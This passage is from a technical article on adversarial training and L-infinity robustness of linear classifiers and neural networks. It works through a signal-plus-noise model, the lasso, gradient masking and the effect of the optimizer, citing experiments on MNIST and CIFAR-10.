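where the sums run over the noise coordinates. Since gⱼwⱼ never exceeds ε|wⱼ|, the noise coordinates contribute nothing positive, so (a − ε)w₁ ≥ 1. Any w that meets the constraints thus has an L2 norm of at least 1/(a − ε). The vector e1/(a − ε) meets them all and has exactly that norm. Every other vector that meets them is longer, because it has either a larger first weight or some nonzero noise weight.

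For n = 100, D = 10,000, σ = 0.1 and a = 1, all the noise averages are below 0.054 with probability at least 99%. Training with ε = 0.054 then produces e1, whose radius is 1, so the classifier withstands attacks more than 18 times larger than those it trained on.

This proof works equally well with any weighted average of the constraints, and the plain average is not quite the best choice. So e1 is the solution as soon as some weighting keeps every noise entry within ε. By the duality argument for the L1 separator, such a weighting exists once ε reaches the largest L1 margin that the noise coordinates can achieve on their own, which is about 0.029 here. That figure and the middle two rows of the table come from the same comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices.

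| Training ε | Nonzero noise weights | Median radius on fresh points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | about 3,200 | 0.057 |
| 0.02 | about 500 | 0.38 |
| 0.054 | 0 | 1 |

The noise averages have a standard deviation of 0.01, so an ε of 0.02 removes about 95% of the noise weights and shrinks the rest. Noisier inputs require a larger ε. At σ = 1, adversarial training gives e1 for ε between about 0.29 and 1. Once σ reaches about 3.5, no ε gives e1, and the L1 max-margin separator also stops using the signal.

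### Which attack size to train with

Faghri and colleagues warn that adversarial training finds the most robust separator only if ε is set to the largest value that any separator can withstand, and finding that value may require training several models. They add that if the adversarial loss cannot reach zero, training may leave an error on one point to gain confidence on the others.

In the signal-plus-noise model, the maximum ε is a bad choice. At ε = a, the attack cancels the signal exactly, so every positive multiple of e1 has the same loss as w = 0. Above a, the zero vector minimises the loss. By the averaged constraint, when ε is at least a and at least every |gⱼ|, the average score under attack cannot be positive, so the average of a convex, decreasing loss is never below its value at w = 0. Any ε from 0.054 to just under 1 gives the most robust separator, so the practitioner can choose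 a value almost 20 times smaller than the maximum and still recover it.

The choice of ε matters little in this model because only one coordinate has an average above the threshold. Suppose instead that there are two clean coordinates, y and 0.9y, and that the noise averages are below ε. The solution then has weights proportional to 1 − ε and 0.9 − ε, so the second coordinate drops out only when ε reaches 0.9. The L1 max-margin separator never uses the second coordinate. The warning of Faghri and colleagues holds here, since only values of ε close to the maximum of 1 give the largest possible radius. But the loss from a smaller ε is small, since the radius is already 0.95 at ε = 0.054. In their synthetic data, all 100 coordinates influence the label, so many of them can stay above the threshold as ε grows, and the choice of ε matters more.

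Stopping short of the maximum can even help. When several clean coordinates are identical, the L1 max-margin problem does not determine how the weight is divided among them. Adversarial training with gradient descent splits it evenly, because that minimises the L2 norm. This increases the L2 radius without reducing the L-infinity radius.

### How long gradient descent takes

Li and colleagues proved convergence only for small steps, with a cap that shrinks exponentially in √d. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* removes that restriction. For the logistic loss and any constant step size, it proves that gradient descent converges to the same separator, and that after t steps the distance between its direction and the limit is of order at most

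ln ln t / ln t.

This expression is 0.28 after a thousand steps and 0.19 after a million. Li and colleagues' bound was of order 1/√ln t. The new rate cannot be improved in general, because the distance divided by this expression tends to 1 when ε = 1/4 and the training points are (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1. That example is delicate because the second entry of the first point exactly equals ε, so under attack that point neither increases nor decreases the second weight.

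The loss can behave much worse than the direction. For any ε below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, the paper constructs a data set on which the adversarial loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss increases infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data it eventually decreases at every step.

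The data set has a single point, with a first coordinate of 2 and 16T⁴ other coordinates of 1/(4T²) each. The solution is e1. When the weight on one of the other coordinates is positive, the attack lowers it by more than the data raises it, so the next step makes it negative and the step after that makes it positive again. Each of these weights stays small, but there are so many that their L1 norm cancels the progress on the first coordinate.

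With ε = 1, the theorem requires at least 65 steps, and 65 steps require about 290 million coordinates in this construction. A milder version of the same effect appears in the signal-plus-noise model. With ε = 0.054, a typical step moves the signal weight by 0.946 units and each noise weight by about 0.054 units, or 540 units across all the noise weights. The noise weights jump back and forth instead of accumulating, while the signal weight keeps growing, but the signal weight needs several hundred steps to outweigh them. After that, the steps and the jumps both shrink with the loss.

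### Regression and the lasso

With squared loss, adversarial training has a finite minimiser, so the choice of method matters much less. The loss at a training point with error r is (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)². When the model fits every output exactly, only ε²‖w‖₁² remains, so the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm has the lowest loss among exact fits. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that when there are more coordinates than the n training points, this minimum-norm fit minimises the adversarial loss if and only if ε is at most 1/(n‖α‖∞), where α solves the dual of the minimum-norm problem.

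The theorem applies to the signal-plus-noise model with the labels as outputs. If every noise average is below a, the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm is e1/a. The dual solution is αᵢ = yᵢ/(na), so the threshold for ε is a. Adversarial training with squared loss therefore recovers e1 for every ε between 0 and a, whereas gradient descent on the exponential or logistic loss needs ε to be at least about 0.029. When ε is tiny, though, all the exact fits have nearly the same loss, so an iterative solver may take a long time to reach the one with the smallest L1 norm.

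Ribeiro and colleagues also compare adversarial training with the lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error. On a diabetes data set with 442 patients and 10 variables, the two methods produced nearly identical sequences of coefficients as ε and λ varied. As the penalty weakens, the lasso approaches the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm only in the limit as λ goes to zero, while adversarial training reaches it abruptly at a positive ε.

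The best λ for the lasso depends on how noisy the outputs are, which is usually unknown. For adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound with ε proportional to M√(log d / n), where M is the largest input entry. This choice of ε does not depend on the output noise. The threshold for recovering e1 has the same form, with the standard deviation of the input noise in place of M. In both cases, ε must exceed the chance correlations between irrelevant coordinates and the quantity being fitted.

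For large n, their recommended ε is above the threshold for exact fitting, so the model no longer reproduces noisy outputs, which can be an advantage. When they predicted a trait of wheat plants from 1,000 genetic markers, well-tuned adversarial training and the lasso clearly beat the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. The difference faded as they added markers.

### When a perfect robust fit does harm

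In classification, too, fitting every training point under attack can be a mistake, even when all the labels are correct. In the classification experiment of Donhauser and colleagues described earlier, the label was the sign of the first of 8,000 standard Gaussian coordinates, and the classifier was trained on 1,000 points with ε = 0.1. As the L2 penalty weakened, the classifier kept getting worse on fresh points, well past the point where it withstood every attack on the training points.

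The target e1 misclassifies some training points under attack, because about 8% of them lie within 0.1 of the true boundary and the attack can push them across it. A separator that fits all the training points under attack has to use noise. Donhauser and colleagues suspected that these crossings might act like label errors, so they repeated the experiment with perturbations that left the first coordinate alone. The results were very similar. In that version e1 classifies every training point correctly under attack, but the point nearest the boundary typically has a first coordinate of only about 0.001. To give that point a score of 1, e1 would need a weight of about 1,000, whereas a separator that uses noise can do it with a smaller norm.

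One explanation for the penalty's benefit is that a strong penalty makes training maximise the average score under attack rather than the minimum. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, where the logistic loss is nearly linear. Training then maximises the average score minus ε‖w‖₁, and the solution is the average of yᵢxᵢ with every entry moved toward zero by ε. A weak penalty leads to the separator with the largest minimum score under attack, which depends on the points nearest the boundary.

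On their data, the signal coordinate averages 0.80, and the averages of the noise coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.032. Thresholding at 0.1 therefore leaves only about 13 noise coordinates. The table compares the two extremes, and its second row uses the comparison theorem. The attack in the last column changes only the noise coordinates.

| Solution | Error on fresh points | Error under attack, ε = 0.1 |
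|---|---|---|
| Very strong penalty | about 2% | about 3% |
| Penalty tending to zero | about 7% | about 30% |

This problem doesn't arise in the signal-plus-noise model because every training point has the same signal, so the average signal equals the minimum. With ε = 0.054, the thresholded average and the robust max-margin separator are both multiples of e1, and the penalty strength affects only their length.

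Donhauser and colleagues also found that flipping enough training labels to make a perfect robust fit impossible lowered the unpenalised classifier's error under attack. They don't recommend this, since a well-chosen penalty always did better. Peng and Yang caution that results about particular exact fits don't rule out more robust ones.

### Adding a penalty in the right norm

An L2 penalty helps on these data, but another penalty may do better. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) add the penalty λΣ|wⱼ|^r to the adversarial loss and ask which r gives the lowest error under attack. They derive the exact error in the limit where the number of points n and the number of coordinates d grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and the entries of the labelling vector are independent draws from one distribution, so the signal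 is confined to a few coordinates only if that distribution puts most of its probability on zero.

With the best λ for each penalty, the L1 penalty beat the L2 penalty under strong L-infinity attacks when data were scarce. Simulations with 1,000 coordinates agreed with the theory. The advantage came from points that a classifier gets right until an attacker moves them. As n/d went to zero, the share of such points vanished under the L1 penalty but not under the L2 or L3 penalty. This advantage is limited because a classifier trained on very few points also makes many errors without any attack.

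With as many data points as coordinates, the best penalty exponent r moved smoothly from 2 toward 1 as the attack grew. The L1 penalty is therefore not always the best choice for L-infinity adversarial training. Vilucchio and colleagues find that a penalty closer to L2 gives lower error against weak attacks on Gaussian data.

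## Does the account carry over to neural networks?

The classifiers so far all use one weight vector for every input. A neural network in effect has a different weight vector at each input, its gradient there, so the radius formula can hold only locally. Even if it holds, three claims need separate evidence: that networks with sparser gradients resist L-infinity attacks better, that the norm associated with the optimizer causes this difference in robustness, and that natural data resemble the signal-plus-noise model.

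### The gradient takes the place of the weights

Let f(x) be a network's output, whose sign is the prediction, and let g be its gradient at x, the list of rates at which f changes with each input coordinate. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear, with an offset, inside each one. As long as a perturbation δ stays inside the region around x,

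f(x + δ) = f(x) + g·δ.

The derivation for linear classifiers then gives

L-infinity radius = y f(x) / ‖g‖₁,

provided that the region contains every perturbation up to that size. With more than two classes, f becomes the output for the correct class minus the output for a competitor, and the radius is the smallest ratio over all competitors.

Faghri and colleagues prove a matching lemma for training sets. If every classifier in a family is linear within some distance of each training point, the most robust is the one with the largest ε for which y f(x) exceeds ε‖g‖₁ at every training point, as long as that ε is smaller than the distance. This condition is demanding because, although almost every input to a ReLU network lies inside a linear region, the region may end far short of the decision boundary.

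To see what can go wrong, take the 401-coordinate classifier from the first worked example, which has a score of s = 1 and a radius of 1/21, or 0.048. Replace its score with

max(0, 10s + 1) − max(0, 10s − 1) − 1.

This equals 10s when s is between −0.1 and 0.1, and is constant at 1 or −1 outside that range. It always has the same sign as s, so every prediction and every true radius stays the same. But the gradient at the input is now zero, so the formula gives an infinite radius and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Starting from a randomly perturbed input doesn't help, because random changes of up to 1/21 almost never bring s down to 0.1. The worst perturbation for the original classifier still works against this one.

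This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which the gradient is close to zero at the input but large nearby. The formula can also underestimate the radius. If s + 9 max(0, s − 0.9) replaces the score s, the output at the input is 1.9 and the gradient is ten times as steep as before. The formula then gives 1.9/210, or 0.009, although the true radius is still 0.048.

A guarantee requires a limit on the gradient throughout the neighbourhood of x, not just at x. If ‖g‖₁ is at most G everywhere within ε of x, the score cannot fall by more than εG. Several training methods penalise the gradient only at the training points, and Faghri and colleagues warn that strong penalties of this kind can produce gradient masking.

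### Sparse projections

Imposing sparsity on the first layer is one way to test whether it helps. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* compares two ways of reducing an image to between 100 and 200 numbers before a network classifies it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the images vary most, and these usually put weight on nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA looks for directions with few nonzero weights. On MNIST, about 5% of the weights were nonzero. Both projections were followed by the same small network, with ReLU layers of 256 and 128 units, and clean accuracy was nearly identical.

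On MNIST, a single step of size ε = 0.1 along the sign of the gradient reduced accuracy to below 80% with PCA but left it above 95% with sparse PCA. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was near chance with PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. Multi-step attacks produced even larger gaps. Sparse PCA also had a clear advantage at moderate ε on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs.

The paper explains the advantage with certificates, which use the radius formula for projected features given earlier. The formula is exact only if a linear classifier follows the projection. The paper argues that sparse components reduce the norm of the combined weights on the raw pixels, but this does not necessarily follow. Five percent of 784 pixels is about 39, so 100 components have about 3,900 nonzero weights, an average of five per pixel. A classifier that uses all the components can therefore still put weight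 on every pixel. The radius also depends on the score, and the paper acknowledges that sparsity doesn't guarantee a larger one. It doesn't report the gradients' L1 norms in the trained networks.

Two of the results suggest that something else contributed. Sparse PCA also helped against L2 attacks, where the Euclidean length of the gradient matters, and sparsity doesn't necessarily reduce that length. Its advantage was only slight under the Square Attack, which alters random squares of the image without using gradients. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, although a weaker attack would also narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a sparse first layer can help a small network, but much weaker evidence of why it helps.

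### An optimizer's norm applies to the parameters

In a linear classifier, the optimizer adjusts the input weights directly, but in a neural network the architecture determines how a norm on the parameters translates into a norm on the input weights.

A network with k hidden units and no ReLUs, whose output is the sum of uⱼ(Wⱼ·x) over the units, is a linear classifier with w = u₁W₁ + … + u_kW_k. The smallest squared Euclidean length of the parameters that produce a given w is 2‖w‖₂, so favoring short parameter vectors still favors a small L2 norm of w. The largest parameter in absolute value can be as small as √(‖w‖∞/k), so the norm behind sign descent still leads to a small L-infinity norm of w.

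Other architectures change which norm is minimised. If each input weight is a difference of two squares, wⱼ = pⱼ² − qⱼ², the smallest possible value of pⱼ² + qⱼ² for a given wⱼ is |wⱼ|, so minimising the Euclidean length of the parameters minimises ‖w‖₁. Tsilivis and colleagues show that, if the loss goes to zero, adversarial training of this model by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for that minimum. They expect this point to be the true minimum but do not prove it.

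A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in the image. For a two-layer linear version, Faghri and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that gradient descent favours a w whose Fourier coefficients (the sizes of the waves that add up to w) have a small L1 norm. The single-coordinate separator e1 has d Fourier coefficients of size 1/√d, so their L1 norm is √d. A vector of the same Euclidean length with equal weight on every coordinate has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, of size 1, so the L1 norm of its coefficients is 1. This architecture therefore favours the evenly spread vector over e1, even though the classifier is still linear and the optimizer is the same.

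For nonlinear networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the margin still depends on the optimizer. It covers smooth networks in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. With decaying step sizes and no stability constant, Adam tends toward a large margin relative to the largest parameter. Muon, a newer optimizer for hidden layers, tends toward a large margin relative to a norm based on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Neither result determines the L1 norm of the input gradient.

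### Optimizers under ordinary training

The available experiments on deep networks compare gradient descent with sign descent or with adaptive methods such as Adam. Tsilivis and colleagues left out coordinate descent because it changes one parameter at a time and is hard to scale. The experiments therefore don't directly test the contrast between the L1 and L2 separators. They can test the prediction that adaptive methods do worse than gradient descent against L-infinity attacks, as they do in Khoury's linear construction.

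In 2019, Khoury trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, and ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The optimizers included stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random subset of the data. The table gives accuracy under L-infinity attack, averaged over ε from zero to a fixed maximum, so a perfect score is 1. Adversarial training used ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

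| Optimizer | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| RMSProp | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| AdaGrad | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods consistently give more robust models, but the results for ordinary training don't show this. On MNIST, the two most robust networks were trained with adaptive methods, RMSProp first and Adam second. At ε = 0.2, RMSProp kept 22% accuracy and Adam kept 7%. On CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum was the most robust method and SGD without momentum the least. One of the attacks uses no gradients, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation for these results. But each figure comes from a single network, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may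 be chance.

A later paper, *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023), gives a much clearer result. It compares SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image data sets, including MNIST, averaging over three training runs. The three methods gave similar clean accuracy, but the networks trained with SGD were the most robust on every data set to L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and Gaussian noise. Results with vision transformers and on an audio data set were consistent with this.

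Different ways of choosing learning rates may explain why the two studies disagree on MNIST. Khoury picked the settings that gave the most robust models on held-out data, while Ma and colleagues picked those that gave the most accurate models. Adaptive methods may be fairly robust at some settings that tuning for accuracy doesn't find. Since most practitioners tune for accuracy, Ma and colleagues' later results are more relevant to ordinary practice.

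However, its results do not point specifically to the L1 norm. Inside a linear region, the change in output under Gaussian noise has a standard deviation proportional to ‖g‖₂, so an advantage under such noise suggests gradients with a smaller L2 norm relative to the score. Ma and colleagues' explanation also relies on the L2 norm. They show that in a regression problem with three coordinates, gradient descent and sign descent both reach almost zero error, but sign descent ends with weights that have a larger L2 norm.

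They also find that networks trained with SGD often have smaller Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant is the most the output can change per unit change in the input. This finding fits the explanation, but the constant grows with the scale of the outputs, so the comparison is informative only if the networks' outputs are of similar size.

### Optimizers under adversarial training

Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on small subsets of MNIST with gradient descent and sign descent, varying ε. The first network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and distinguished 2s from 7s. Without an attack, the two methods gave similar test accuracy. With ε = 0.2 in both training and testing, test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign descent, on average over three runs, although the networks trained by either method classified every attacked training image correctly.

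This is the opposite of what the linear account suggests. Without its ReLUs, the network would be the two-layer linear model above, for which gradient descent has the better worst-case guarantee against L-infinity attacks. But that guarantee covers only training points, and when many pixels are informative, maximizing the margin in a different norm may give better robustness on new images.

For a convolutional network trained on all ten digits, gradient descent was instead more accurate under attack than sign descent. Its lead grew as ε increased and the number of training images fell. But the learning rates were 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for sign descent, which diverged at larger values. Both experiments used an attack of only ten steps, so a stronger one might change the accuracies. The experiments show that the choice of algorithm can matter more under adversarial training than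 without it, but the algorithm's norm did not predict which one would be more accurate under attack.

Khoury's results suggest that the optimizer matters less after adversarial training, at least on MNIST, where the spread in the table fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Some difference remained. At the ε used in training, accuracy on MNIST was 91.5% for SGD and 83.5% for AdaGrad, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45% for SGD with momentum and 34% for RMSProp. The CIFAR-10 comparison may favour SGD, because Khoury describes a schedule for lowering the learning rate only for the two SGD variants.

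Another prediction from linear models failed on CIFAR-10. In a linear classifier, an L1 penalty gives the largest training L-infinity radius as its strength goes to zero. Faghri and colleagues ran the analogous experiment with TRADES, which penalises changes in a network's predictions under attack, and found that robustness fell as the penalty weakened. They suggest that a larger network and longer training might reverse this. The analogy is loose because TRADES does not penalise a norm of the weights.

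A network's fragility also does not prove that the norm was wrong, because gradient training can produce non-robust networks for other reasons. Vardi and co-authors proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in 2022.

### Do natural images look like signal plus noise?

The signal-plus-noise model applies only if a classifier can ignore many coordinates without losing accuracy. Ma and colleagues looked for such coordinates among the spatial frequencies of images. Most of the variation in natural images is at low frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness, rather than at high frequencies, which are fine detail. Ma and colleagues found that removing some frequencies from the training images had almost no effect on test accuracy. Networks trained with Adam or RMSProp on the original images were still sensitive to perturbations at those frequencies.

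Faghri and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity when they attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network while limiting the size of each Fourier coefficient. In their example, high-frequency perturbations succeeded at a limit of 8/255, while low-frequency ones needed 50/255.

These results resemble the model in that networks respond to parts of the input they don't need. But the irrelevant directions here are frequencies, whereas an L-infinity attack limits the change to each pixel. A classifier that uses a single frequency puts weight on nearly every pixel, as with the evenly spread signal considered earlier, where the L2 separator did better than the L1 separator on new points. So sparse weights on frequencies don't imply sparse weights on pixels.

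The removal experiment also does not show that the removed frequencies are noise. They may carry real information about the class that other frequencies duplicate, which would make them more like the weakly informative coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues. Training a network on the removed frequencies alone would help distinguish these possibilities, because the network should do no better than chance on new images if those frequencies are pure noise.
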